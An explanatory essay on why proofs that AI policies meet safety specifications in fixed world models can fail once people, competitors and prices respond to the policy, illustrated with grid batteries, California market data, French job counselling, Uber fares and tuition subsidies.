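# How people's reactions and price changes invalidate AI policies verified against fixed models

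## What a verified policy assumes about the people around it

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written requirement. Engineers use it on processors, compilers, aircraft controllers and other systems where a rare fault can have serious consequences. Some AI safety researchers want to extend it to AI systems that act in the world, for example by scheduling electric car charging or ordering a hospital's drugs. Each system follows a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. To prove anything about a policy's results, an engineer first has to describe how the system's surroundings work, and the proof applies to the surroundings as described.

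A model of an aircraft's surroundings mostly needs to get the physics right, since air doesn't behave differently when a new autopilot is installed. But drivers, shoppers, suppliers and rival firms notice a new policy, or its effect on the prices they pay, and adjust. A proof about the policy can then be mathematically correct even though the model it relies on no longer matches how people behave.

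### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general form of the approach, in which an AI system is "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that engineers produce from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of the environment that engineers use to predict what would happen if the AI system gave a certain output. The safety specification defines mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that proves the policy meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

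Verification needs a world model because the interesting requirements are about outcomes. Without one, an engineer can prove that a charging controller never sends a command above 7 kilowatts, but not that the cable under the street won't overheat, because that depends on what else draws power from it.

Let S be the possible states of the world, A the actions open to the AI system and O the observations it can receive. A policy π gives a probability distribution over actions for every history of observations and actions. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. Using a set lets the modeller express uncertainty about the exact odds. A specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π,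 m), and the system passes if the result lies in a permissible range.

Dalrymple and colleagues set three criteria for this. The specification should encode society's risk criteria, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee. The world model should cover "all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment" that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should over-approximate them, allowing for more outcomes than can occur so that it misses none. If a new tariff makes people cook later in the evening, and later cooking affects whether the cable overheats, the model should include when people cook.

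Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that this criterion is hard to meet. Engineers have built adequate world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, but they write that a handmade model may never be accurate enough for AI systems that interact directly with human users or the world economy. Their suggestions include learning the model from data and representing people by nondeterminism, which means listing the things a person might do and requiring the proof to hold for each of them.

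### The environment that the policy produces

Call the engineer's model of the environment W. Once an operator switches the policy on and people respond to it, the environment becomes W(π), which depends on the policy. With a target of, say, 99 per cent, the problem fits on one line:

proved: ψ(π, W) ≥ 0.99, needed: ψ(π, W(π)) ≥ 0.99

The step from the left side to the right is valid only if W and W(π) agree in the respects that matter to the specification. In a fixed model, prices and other people's behaviour do not depend on the policy being examined. Such a model may well have been accurate when the engineer built it. The data were collected while an older policy π₀ was running, so W is in effect W(π₀).

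Suppose a cable that serves one district can carry 10 megawatts, and the district draws 4 megawatts at 2 a.m. A company manages 500 electric cars there, each with a 7-kilowatt charger, and its policy charges all of them at 2 a.m. because electricity is usually cheapest then. That adds 3.5 megawatts, for a total of 7.5, so the policy meets the specification "the load never exceeds 10 megawatts". A competitor then sees the savings and sells the same schedule to another 500 car owners, which raises the load to 4 + 3.5 + 3.5 = 11 megawatts and violates the specification. The proof was valid, but the engineer had modeled everyone else's demand as a constant 4 megawatts, when it actually depended on the policy and rose to 7.5 after the launch.

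In the formal definition, the world model takes a state and an action as inputs, but not the policy. It can still represent many reactions. If the state includes the market price, for example, a large purchase today can raise tomorrow's price inside the model. Reactions to the policy as a whole are harder to represent, such as those of a seller who reads the published rule and rearranges his business before the AI system acts. The modeller would have to include the seller's knowledge of the rule in the state, or build a separate world model for each candidate policy and check ψ(π, W(π)) directly. The definition permits both. A fixed model that omits a relevant reaction therefore violates the criterion on future effects, but verification does not reveal the violation, because the verifier checks the policy only against the model the engineer supplies.

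Dalrymple and colleagues allow for a world model that may be wrong. In their simplest case, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step a day, this lower bound after a year is about 0.69 if ε = 0.001 and under 0.03 if ε = 0.01. The bound is therefore very sensitive to ε, and an engineer who estimates ε from records made before the launch has measured how often the model is wrong while people are still reacting to the old policy.

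Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every strategy for making AI safe rests on some assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems a sound reply to sceptics who think the social world is too complicated for this approach. People can write down, dispute and sometimes measure the assumption that "W does not depend on π", though that doesn't mean anyone will check it.

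### Partial and general equilibrium

In economics, an equilibrium is a state in which no participant gains by changing only its own action. Partial-equilibrium analysis covers one market or group and holds prices and behaviour everywhere else constant. A general-equilibrium effect is a policy's effect after prices, entry and behaviour in all connected markets have adjusted.

Suppose a large hospital group starts keeping eight weeks' supply of a certain drug instead of four. An analyst who looks only at the group's own stock, and holds the supplier's prices and delivery times constant, will find fewer shortages. But other hospitals then wait longer for deliveries and start to hoard as well, and the supplier raises its price. After a year or two, the higher price may attract a second manufacturer, and shortages may become rarer than they were before the policy. The general-equilibrium effect,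 which includes these responses, can therefore be smaller than the partial effect the analyst found, opposite to it, or in some cases better. The analyst cannot tell which from the group's stock alone.

A fixed model holds more constant than most partial-equilibrium analysis, which usually lets the price move in the one market under study. This simplification is often harmless. A small clinic can double its stock without affecting anyone else, so economists call it a price taker. But engineers often test a policy at the scale of a clinic, and operators then run it at the scale of a hospital group, whose purchases can move prices.

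### Four reactions

The simplest way for W to come to depend on π is through price changes. If everyone with an electric car waits for the cheapest hour to charge, the added demand raises the price in that hour. Home energy management software often leaves this effect out. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Energy Networks* (2024), a survey of systems in which many learning programs act at once, describes a method in which a neural network forecasts electricity prices and solar output while a separate learning algorithm schedules each appliance. If the forecast does not depend on the schedules, the method uses a fixed model of the price. That is reasonable for one house but doubtful when a million houses run the same software.

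People also change their habits. A shopper who learns that the bakery halves its prices at six o'clock stops buying bread at five. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in. Its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but that inference may no longer hold if human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

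Some participants go further and exploit the rules. A taxi driver paid by distance, for example, takes the long way round. Unlike a change of habit, this involves searching for an action that the rule rewards but its designer never intended. Records of past behaviour are little help in predicting what such a search will find.

Finally, others copy the policy. A short cut through back streets saves ten minutes until every driver's phone recommends it. Researchers who study energy use in buildings have long known a version of this problem. The tests in *GridLearn* (2021), a framework for training the controllers of many buildings on one network, include the extreme case in which all the buildings act at once. This can make demand swing back and forth, which engineers call the rebound effect.

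The four overlap in practice. In the cable example, a competitor copies a schedule, and if enough others do the same, the price at 2 a.m. will move too.

### ARIA's choice of grids and supply chains

These questions matter in practice because the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, planned to verify AI policies in markets and networks full of people. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of ARIA's £59 million programme of that name, listed balancing electricity grids and managing supply chains among four possible areas for an early demonstration. The demonstration was meant to show that AI with quantitative safety guarantees could beat existing operations in a setting where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

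The thesis gave seven criteria for a suitable area. Among other things, scientists should already understand the area in principle, small differences in starting conditions should not make the predictions unreliable, and the main difficulty should be that "there's just a lot of moving parts". None of the criteria concerns whether people in the area would respond to the policy, so an applicant could meet all seven with a fixed model. Dalrymple did want models to include links of this sort, such as a lockdown changing the demand on the power grid, and to cover all the causal pathways by which an AI system might cause harm.

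ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals from that August, offered £5.4 million to about ten teams and announced a second phase of a little over £8 million for two to four of them. Its examples included real-time power dispatch and last-mile delivery routing, and its stretch goal was for an operator to be using such a system in practice by 2028. Nine teams went ahead, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of them, SAGEflex, works on coordinating millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries in Great Britain using many learning programs that each make local decisions. Grid operators had not adopted this technique because it lacked safety guarantees. *ARIA SAGEflex*, from PSAL Oxford, the laboratory behind the project, reports a method for coordinating large populations of such devices that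 accounts for network constraints and uncertainty. It also estimates that these devices could provide flexibility equivalent to multiple large power plants. A system controlling that much flexibility may be large enough to affect the prices it responds to.

Another team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

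In November 2025 ARIA stopped the programme's machine-learning strand before choosing a team for the main phase. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. In 2026 the agency dropped the planned second phase for grids, supply chains and other physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, where it is now spending £22 million on eight projects. The programme's current page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives three reasons: AI had advanced faster than projected, the hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available had proved false, and the need for guaranteed tools was most acute and urgent in cybersecurity. Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement to run powerful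 AI only behind such checks had become less likely.

Nobody at ARIA gave people's reactions as a reason for the decision, and it should not be read as a judgment about them. The first-phase projects will run to their scheduled end. Ammann still names grid balancing and supply chains as later ambitions, and has not ruled out another call for applications in 2027.

Verifying software is easier in one respect, because a proof can cover every input an attacker might send, so the engineer doesn't need to predict what the attacker will do. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that hackers have still broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

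### A false property and an unmodelled harm

People's reactions can undo a guarantee in two ways. They can make the specified property false, as when the load on the cable reaches 11 megawatts, or they can leave it true but cause harm in something the model leaves out. Suppose the competitor never arrives and the load stays at 7.5 megawatts. The specification, which concerns only the cable, still holds. But the extra demand at night pushes up the night tariff, and households with electric storage heaters, most of which own no electric car, pay more to keep warm.

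This difference affects whether monitoring can detect the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that operators monitor an AI system while it runs, look for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and hand over to a backup controller if they find any. A meter reading of 11 on the cable where the model predicts 7.5 is such a sign. The heating bills give no such sign, because a model of cable loads makes no predictions about bills that an observation could contradict.

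The criterion on future effects covers only those relevant to the specification, so a system can meet the whole definition of guaranteed safety and still raise heating bills. Whoever writes the specification is responsible for fixing this. Dalrymple's thesis suggests a broad specification that sets an upper limit on the probability that the AI system harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. If "harm" includes an unaffordable heating bill, the bills become relevant and the modeller has to predict them. That requires a model of how suppliers set tariffs and how households respond, and an error in that model can make the broader specification false.

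## When a policy is large enough to move prices

In the cable example, the rise in the night tariff depends on how much power the cars buy and how strongly power stations and other customers react to a higher price. A price taker ignores its own effect on prices when making decisions, either because it is too small to matter, like the clinic, or because it acts as if it were. Using a fixed model means treating every policy as a price taker's, whatever its size.

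*A Learning-based Optimal Market Bidding Strategy for Price-Maker Energy Storage* (Badoual and Moura, 2021) describes a typical price-taking controller for a large battery that buys power when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. The controller forecasts prices over the coming day, finds the schedule that would earn the most at those prices, carries out the first step, and then repeats the calculation. It treats the forecast prices as fixed, so it ignores the effect of the battery's own bids on the price. In a simulated market built on Australian demand data, a learning algorithm that adjusted the bids to account for this effect earned more than the price-taking controller.

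### How far an extra purchase raises the price

Suppose that for every $1 rise in the price of a megawatt-hour, sellers offer s more megawatts and other buyers take d fewer. These numbers are the slopes of supply and demand. Supply equals demand at first, and then someone buys an additional q megawatts. The price has to rise by an amount Δp at which the extra power from sellers and the power that other buyers give up add up to q:

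s·Δp + d·Δp = q, and therefore Δp = q / (s + d)

A purchase of q megawatts raises the price by q / (s + d) dollars, and a sale of q megawatts lowers it by the same amount. If s is 200 and d is 50, a purchase of 1,000 megawatts raises the price by 1,000 / 250, or $4.

*Community Energy Storage Management for Welfare Optimization Using a Markov Decision Process* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses an equivalent formula, adjusted for charging losses, to run a community-owned battery. The formula is practical because the operator needs only a price forecast and the two slopes, not every competitor's bid. Deng and colleagues argue that the supply slope near the forecast price is fairly stable, because conventional power stations don't change their bidding much, so an operator can estimate it from past market data. The formula is a straight-line approximation and becomes less reliable as purchases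 grow.

### A battery that narrows its own spread

Midday power costs $20 per megawatt-hour because the sun is shining, and evening power costs $60. Batteries buy q gigawatts at midday and sell the same amount in the evening. With the slopes above, each gigawatt of trading raises the midday price by $4 and lowers the evening price by $4. The spread, which is what the batteries earn on each megawatt-hour, is then

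(60 − 4q) − (20 + 4q) = 40 − 8q

| Trading (GW) | Midday price | Evening price | Actual spread | Spread in the fixed model | Actual earnings per hour of trading | Earnings in the fixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $20.04 | $59.96 | $39.92 | $40 | $399 | $400 |
| 1.25 | $25 | $55 | $30 | $40 | $37,500 | $50,000 |
| 2.5 | $30 | $50 | $20 | $40 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| 5 | $40 | $40 | $0 | $40 | $0 | $200,000 |

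For a single 10-megawatt battery, the fixed model's profit forecast is too high by 0.2 per cent of the forecast, a negligible error. At 2.5 gigawatts the forecast is twice the true profit, and at 5 gigawatts the true profit is zero. Real batteries lose some energy, so their profit runs out sooner. If they return 85 per cent of the energy they take in, it reaches zero at evening sales of about 3.8 gigawatts.

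Suppose an engineer proves that the policy always earns at least $30 per megawatt-hour. In the fixed model, the proof holds at any size, with a margin of $10. In the real market, the property holds only while 40 − 8q is at least 30, so q can be at most 1.25 gigawatts. Because q is the total for everyone who buys at midday and sells in the evening, an operator with 0.5 gigawatts loses its guarantee once its rivals' trading passes 0.75 gigawatts, even if its own policy and fleet stay the same.

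### What price takers and price makers maximise

A price maker, unlike a price taker, accounts for its own effect on the price. Let c be the cost of battery wear per megawatt-hour traded. A price taker trades whenever the spread exceeds c. This condition doesn't depend on how much it trades, so in the simplest case it runs either at full power or not at all.

A price maker that owns all the batteries earns (40 − 8q)q − cq. One more unit adds 40 − 16q − c to this profit, so the price maker stops expanding when that amount reaches zero. The extra 8q is the loss on the power it was already trading, because each additional purchase raises the price of all its midday power and each additional sale lowers the price of all its evening power. If wear costs nothing (c = 0), the price maker stops at 2.5 gigawatts and earns $50,000 an hour. Many price takers with enough batteries between them would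 continue to 5 gigawatts and earn nothing.

Anjos, Cruise and Solà Vilalta (2020), in *Control of Two Energy Storage Units with Market Impact*, apply this reasoning to two stores modelled on Cruachan and Dinorwig, British power stations that store energy by pumping water uphill. They assume that each gigawatt bought raises the hourly price by 5 per cent, a figure they take from earlier work. When both stations pump at full power, 2.5 gigawatts combined, the price rises by 12.5 per cent, but the cost of buying the last megawatt-hour rises by 25 per cent, because buying it also raises the price of all the others. A controller that uses only the market price would miss half of that increase.

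A generator that withholds output to keep the price up makes the same calculation as the price maker here. Some researchers use a bilevel model, which computes the market's response inside the operator's optimization problem, though Badoual and Moura point out that this requires knowing how other participants bid.

### Who else pays and who gains

At 2.5 gigawatts of trading, power costs $10 more per megawatt-hour at midday and $10 less in the evening. Solar farms therefore earn more at midday, and gas plants earn less in the evening. An office that is empty by six o'clock pays more, while a family that cooks and watches television in the evening pays less. If other customers use 20 gigawatts at midday and 25 in the evening, they pay roughly $200,000 more for each midday hour and roughly $250,000 less for each evening hour. A fixed model omits all these gains and losses, which affect even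 people who own no battery and don't know the policy exists.

The trade still creates value overall because it replaces expensive evening generation with cheap midday generation. At 2.5 gigawatts, it is worth $75,000 per hour of trading, and the battery owners keep $50,000 of that. At 5 gigawatts, it is worth $100,000 per hour, but all of it goes to other people. If we ignore losses and the cost of building batteries, 5 gigawatts is therefore the best size for the market as a whole, but it would fail a specification based on the owners' earnings.

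Different owners therefore want to use the battery differently. Deng and colleagues note that consumers who own storage tend to use it too much, because they also gain from cheaper evening power, while producers who own it tend to use it too little. Their controller counts the community's gains and losses from price changes as well as the battery's profit. In their case studies, it produced larger total benefits than a controller that maximised profit alone.

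### Many small users of one algorithm

A 5-kilowatt household battery changes the price in this example by $0.00002. Its owner is a price taker, and verifying its controller against a fixed price introduces an error far too small to measure. But a million such batteries add up to 5 gigawatts. If they all run the same software and receive the same price forecast, they buy and sell in the same hours, and the spread disappears. The proofs for all million controllers can then be wrong, even though the fixed-price assumption is nearly exact for each battery on its own.

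Dumitrescu, Silvente and Tankov (2024), in *Price impact and long-term profitability of energy storage*, prove a formal version of this. In their model of the French electricity market, identical stores, each taking the price as given, together trade exactly as one large store would. That large store also takes the price as given, and doesn't hold back as a monopolist would. In a simplified version without random shocks, a very small amount of storage leaves prices as they were, and as the amount grows without limit, the price becomes the same all day. Treating many small users as one large user therefore gives the right effect on the price if that user is assumed to take the price as given, but a real single owner would have had a reason to stop at 2.5 gigawatts.

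Anjos and colleagues show why verifying one device at a time can go wrong. If prices don't respond to trading, the best joint schedule for two stores is just the best schedule for each, so an engineer can check them separately. Once trading moves the price, the best action for one store depends on what the other is doing.

What makes small users add up is that they act together. Imagine a million water heaters that each draw 2 kilowatts and are on half the time. If they switch on and off independently, their total stays near 1 gigawatt and typically strays from it by about 1 megawatt, because the individual variations cancel out. If they all follow the same signal, the total jumps between 0 and 2 gigawatts. At $4 per gigawatt, the first variation moves the price by less than a cent and the second by $8. It doesn't take perfect coordination either. With N devices whose individual demand has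 standard deviation σ, and a correlation ρ between any two of them, the standard deviation of the total is

σ·√(N(1 + (N − 1)ρ))

For the million heaters, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the typical variation from 1 megawatt to 100 megawatts. A test on a few dozen homes would probably not detect a correlation that small.

Timing can make matters worse when each price depends on how people reacted to the last one. *Volatility of Power Grids Under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2012) studies this feedback when utilities pass the wholesale price of electricity straight on to consumers, who adjust their use and so change the next price. The paper shows that the system becomes more volatile, and eventually unstable, as consumers become more sensitive to price relative to producers.

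In a simple model with straight-line supply and demand, consumers choose how much power to use based on the last price they saw, and the new price is the one at which power stations will meet that demand. Each step multiplies any deviation from the equilibrium price by −d/s, where d and s are the amounts by which demand falls and supply rises for each dollar increase in price. If s is 200 and d is 50, a price that starts $10 too high is next $2.50 too low, then about 60 cents too high, and soon settles at equilibrium. But if automatic devices make customers much more responsive and d rises to 240, a price that starts $10 too high is next $12 too low, then $14.40 too high, then about $17.30 too low, and the swings keep growing until something outside the model stops them.

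Because of the delay, this result does not contradict the price-impact formula, in which a larger d makes the price move less. Customers who react while the market is still setting the price absorb part of a shock, but customers who react to the previous price all do so at once, too late to absorb it. The rebound that researchers found when every building in a network responded at once has a similar cause.

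### Battery revenue in California

California has built batteries fast enough for these effects to matter in practice. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs the grid and the wholesale market for most of the state. According to its *2024 Special Report on Battery Storage* (2025), battery capacity in its area grew from about 500 megawatts in 2020 to 13,000 in December 2024. The batteries' average output at its evening peak rose from 2,700 megawatts in 2023 to 5,700 in 2024. Between 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. in 2024, charging made up 14.7 per cent of all demand.

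Over the same period, batteries' net market revenue per kilowatt of capacity fell from $103 in 2022 to $78 in 2023 and $53 in 2024. CAISO's market monitor attributes the fall in 2024 largely to lower peak energy prices and lower loads than in 2023. When demand is lower, the grid needs its most expensive power stations less often, so batteries would have earned less even if nobody had built more of them. The added batteries may well have contributed to the lower peak prices, as in the worked example, where more batteries narrow the spread, but the monitor doesn't estimate by how much. In the example, 40 − 8q can shrink because the 40 falls or because q rises, and revenue figures alone can't separate the two effects. Separating them would require an estimate of what 2024 prices would have been with the 2023 fleet.

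CAISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) gives the monitor's figures for 2025. Batteries with a full year of operation earned nearly $35 per kilowatt for energy and $9 for regulation, the small, second-to-second adjustments that keep supply and demand in balance. Their sum isn't comparable with the $53 for 2024, which includes other payments. Energy made up about 82 per cent of battery revenue in 2024, or roughly $43 per kilowatt, so earnings from energy probably fell again in 2025.

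Demand in California also fell again, by 2 per cent, but this time the monitor included storage among the causes of cheaper power. After adjusting for the cost of gas and of greenhouse gas permits, it found that wholesale costs fell by about 24 per cent, mainly because demand was lower, renewables and storage produced more, and there was no repeat of the tight supply that had raised prices in January 2024. Kurlinski (2026) presented these results in *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* and reported that batteries were frequently the marginal resource in the evening peak, so their bids set the price. Such a fleet affects prices as a whole, even if each owner reasonably acts as a price taker.

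Other conditions have also kept changing. The battery fleet has reached 17.4 gigawatts, according to ESS News' *Gridmatic study shows big gap in grid-scale battery performance in California* (2026), which also reports that bidding strategy and day-to-day operation explain much of the difference in revenue between batteries. Modo Energy's *CAISO May 2026* (2026) puts the average daily price spread that month at $119 per megawatt, down from $165 a year earlier. It points to a new 3.5-gigawatt wind project that added supply in the evening, so batteries can't account for the whole fall.

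The monitor's own simulation gives a cleaner example of the fixed-price error. With 2025 prices held fixed, a new 100-megawatt battery on the most profitable schedule could have earned $39 per kilowatt that year from energy and another $39 from regulation. The energy figure is close to the $35 that real batteries earned, and part of the gap presumably arises because the simulated schedule was set with prices known in advance. The prices already reflected the existing fleet, and 100 more megawatts would hardly have changed them.

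The regulation figure is more than four times the real one. The market needed an average of 470 megawatts of upward and 960 of downward regulation, and over 13,000 megawatts of batteries were competing to supply it. If they shared this demand in proportion to their capacity, a 100-megawatt battery would supply about 11 megawatts. CAISO's monitor acknowledges that its model likely overstates regulation revenue for this reason. A price taker assumes that its sales don't change the price and that it can sell as much as it likes at that price. In a small market, the second assumption can be as wrong as the first.

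Something similar happened in South Australia after the Hornsdale battery opened in December 2017. Badoual and Moura report that the battery earned more than 55 per cent of the state's revenue from frequency control, a service much like regulation, and that prices for the service fell by 90 per cent. They attribute this to the battery's size and to a speed that older plants could not match.

### When a fixed price is accurate enough

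The price-impact formula gives a validity condition, a limit within which a result from a fixed model still holds. If Q is the total additional trading, the spread shrinks by 2Q/(s + d). To keep the error below a tolerance τ, the total must satisfy

Q ≤ τ(s + d)/2

With the slopes in the example and a tolerance of $10, this gives the 1,250 megawatts found earlier. A fixed price is therefore accurate enough when total trading is small compared with the market, other sellers and buyers respond strongly to price, and the policy's users don't all act at the same time.

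The slopes are the hardest part to estimate. Dumitrescu and colleagues estimated the French supply slope from the offers that sellers submitted in 2016 and 2017. On average, sellers offered about 152 more megawatts for each €1 rise in price, so a gigawatt of extra demand would raise the price by about €6.60. Their model treats demand as unresponsive to price, so d is zero, and for a tolerance of €10 the limit is about 760 megawatts. But the standard deviation of the slope was 108 megawatts per euro. In an hour when the slope is one standard deviation below average, a gigawatt moves the price by about €23 and the limit drops to about 220 megawatts. An engineer who uses the average slope will therefore set the limit too high in some hours, which may include those when supply is scarce and the guarantee matters most.

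The price spread available to a battery without competitors also changes over the years. Dumitrescu and colleagues simulated French scenarios to 2050 in which both storage and renewable power expand. More storage on its own cut the revenue of each store considerably. Yet average revenue rose in every scenario, by 150 to 400 per cent between 2020 and 2050, because more wind and solar power made prices vary more. This result depends on some strong assumptions, including that the supply slope stays the same for thirty years. But it means that a fixed model can also underestimate future revenue if its prices come from a period with less wind and solar power.

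An operator also has to know Q, most of which may belong to competitors. ESS News notes that CAISO publishes its market data without identifying individual batteries, so an operator there can't easily tell which rivals follow a similar strategy. But the market monitor publishes the fleet's total capacity and its average charging and discharging in each hour, so the operator can check a limit on those totals. If the limit covers only the operator's own share of the market, the operator can comply with it even as competitors' trading eliminates the spread.

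## Why effects measured on a few people change when everyone is covered

Engineers building a fixed model of a battery's surroundings can look up electricity prices. For a policy that advises job seekers or directs drivers, engineers usually have to learn its effect from a trial that compares people who are given the policy with people who aren't. They can then put the measured effect into a world model and verify the policy against that model. But the trial measures the effect when few people have the policy, and the operator may want to give it to everybody.

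Suppose the policy covers a share p of the people in a market. Let Y₁(p) be the average outcome for the people it covers and Y₀(p) the average for everyone else. A trial measures Y₁(p) − Y₀(p). Anyone planning to extend the policy to everybody needs Y₁(1) − Y₀(0), the difference between the average outcome when everyone is covered and the average when nobody is.

The trial gives the right answer if neither average depends on p. That is a fair assumption for a blood pressure pill, because one patient's pill doesn't affect another patient's health. Statisticians call it interference when treating one person changes another's outcome. Interference is common in markets, where the people a policy helps may take opportunities from others, newcomers may arrive, and wages and prices may change.

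### Displacement in French job markets

In 2007 the French government decided to hire private agencies to help young graduates who had been unemployed or underemployed for at least six months. Each graduate was supposed to meet an assigned caseworker every week. The agency earned three-quarters of its fee only if the graduate found a lasting job and stayed in work. Most earlier studies of such counselling had found that it helped. But a graduate who gets a job thanks to counselling may have taken one that another applicant would otherwise have got.

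Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) used two lotteries in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* The first set the share of eligible graduates who would get the offer in each of 235 local job markets at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. The second picked the individuals within each market. The markets at 0 per cent provide Y₀(0), which an ordinary trial doesn't observe.

Among graduates who had no job at the start, those offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job after eight months than those in the same markets without an offer. But the graduates without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than graduates in markets where nobody got counselling. Compared with graduates in those markets, the offer improved a graduate's chances by only 0.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An ordinary trial would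 have shown an effect of 2.5 points, and more than four-fifths of that would have been harm to the comparison group. *Job Placement and Displacement* (2013), a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, reports that even the 2.5-point gap had disappeared after twelve months.

The evidence for displacement is limited. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and it appears among men but not women, a difference Crépon and colleagues can't fully explain. They also didn't find that losses grew with the share of graduates who got the offer. They think the trial may have been too weak to show this, because eligible graduates made up only 19 per cent of young job seekers on average. Raising the share from 25 to 75 per cent therefore changed the proportion of all young job seekers with an offer by less than 10 points, and only 35 per cent of those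 with an offer enrolled. Even markets where every eligible graduate got the offer were far from covering all young job seekers.

Displacement happens when employers don't create enough new jobs to absorb the extra searching, so it should be worse when jobs are scarce. Crépon and colleagues found it strongest in high-unemployment areas during the recession that began in 2008. J-PAL puts the loss at 7.7 points in the most competitive job markets. But displacement isn't inevitable. An evaluation of Britain's New Deal for young unemployed people, which Crépon and colleagues cite, found no significant harm to young people outside the programme.

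An AI system that coaches job seekers could have the same problem. Suppose its specification requires users to be more likely to find work than non-users. The system could meet that requirement in every town without adding any jobs, as long as its users got jobs that non-users would otherwise have had.

### Entry and exit after Uber changed its fares

A policy that makes a line of work more rewarding also attracts new workers, who compete with the people already there. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, followed this process week by week at Uber in 36 American cities, over 138 weeks from June 2014. Uber changed its base fare several times in every city, often on different dates, so the researchers could compare cities where the fare had just changed with cities where it hadn't.

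A 10 per cent fare rise increased drivers' hourly earnings by about 6 per cent in the first week, but by only about 1 per cent in the eighth. More drivers were active by then, each of them worked longer, and riders took fewer trips because of the higher fare. Apart from Uber's commission, a driver's hourly earnings are roughly

base fare × surge multiplier × share of working time with a passenger

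where the surge multiplier is the factor by which Uber raises fares when riders outnumber available cars. In the long run, a 10 per cent rise in the base fare lowered the average multiplier by about 2 per cent and the share of time with a passenger by about 7 per cent. Since 1.10 × 0.98 × 0.93 is almost exactly 1, earnings ended up roughly where they began. Hall and colleagues' direct estimate is a rise of 0.7 per cent, with a margin of error that includes zero.

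Suppose Uber had instead raised pay for only a hundred drivers in a large city, as a platform might do in an experiment. Those drivers would have kept nearly the whole gain, because a hundred people working longer hours don't make anyone else noticeably less busy. The result would have been accurate for those drivers, but it would have badly overestimated the gain from raising every driver's pay.

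A fare cut has the opposite effect. Drivers work less, and those still on the road spend more of their time with passengers. Uber's planning seems to have ignored this. Hall and colleagues describe press reports about leaked spreadsheets that calculated how many more trips a driver would need after a fare cut to earn as much as before. The spreadsheets were in effect a fixed model, because they left out how the cut would change the number of riders and drivers.

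After a fare rise, riders paid more and waited about 6 per cent less for a car. Hall and colleagues conclude that riders were probably worse off overall and that drivers gained a little, since drivers chose to work more. Uber chose each city's fares rather than assigning them at random, and Hall and Knoepfle were Uber employees and shareholders. But Hall and colleagues found no sign that earnings in the affected cities were already following a different trend before the fare changed.

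The adjustment took only eight weeks. In an earlier version of the study, Hall and colleagues attribute this speed to drivers choosing their own hours and new drivers joining easily. The 2023 version compares Uber drivers with American estate agents, who earn a fixed percentage of the sale price. Higher house prices don't raise agents' earnings in the long run either, because more agents compete for the sales, but for them the long run was ten years.

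### Graduate wages and the tuition subsidy

A tuition subsidy makes college cheaper, so more people go. Economists have usually estimated the increase by comparing places with different fees, then applied the result to a national subsidy. But if a national subsidy produces many more graduates, employers can pay each of them less, and college becomes less attractive.

Heckman, Lochner and Taber (1998), in *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects*, simulated a $500 tuition subsidy in a model of the American economy calibrated to data from the mid-1980s. With wages fixed, college attendance rose by 5.3 per cent. When wages could adjust, it rose by 0.46 per cent in the long run. The conventional estimate, which holds wages fixed, was therefore more than ten times too high. Both figures depend on the model's assumptions about how students decide and how employers set wages.

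A short calculation, much simpler than their model, shows how strong the feedback has to be. Suppose that each additional 1 per cent of attendance lowers graduate wages by enough to discourage k per cent. If the subsidy would raise attendance by E₀ at fixed wages, the final rise E satisfies

E = E₀ − kE, and therefore E = E₀ / (1 + k)

With E₀ = 5.3 and E = 0.46, k is about 10.5. It is this large because students in the model respond strongly to the wages they expect, and those wages respond strongly to the number of graduates. An estimate in *Human Capital Formation and General Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (Heckman, Lochner and Taber, 1999) implies that a 10 per cent increase in graduate skills, relative to high-school skills, lowers their relative price by about 7 per cent. If employers could easily replace one kind of worker with the other, wages would move less and k would be smaller.

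The same paper uses the model to study replacing a progressive tax on wages with a flat one. University attendance rises by 18.79 per cent when wages and interest rates are fixed, but by 0.26 per cent when they adjust.

How soon the gap appears depends on what wages students expect. If they foresee the fall in graduate wages, the subsidy has little effect on enrolment from the start. If they assume that today's wages will last, enrolment at first rises by nearly as much as the conventional estimate predicts, so even a national programme could appear to confirm the fixed model for its first few years.

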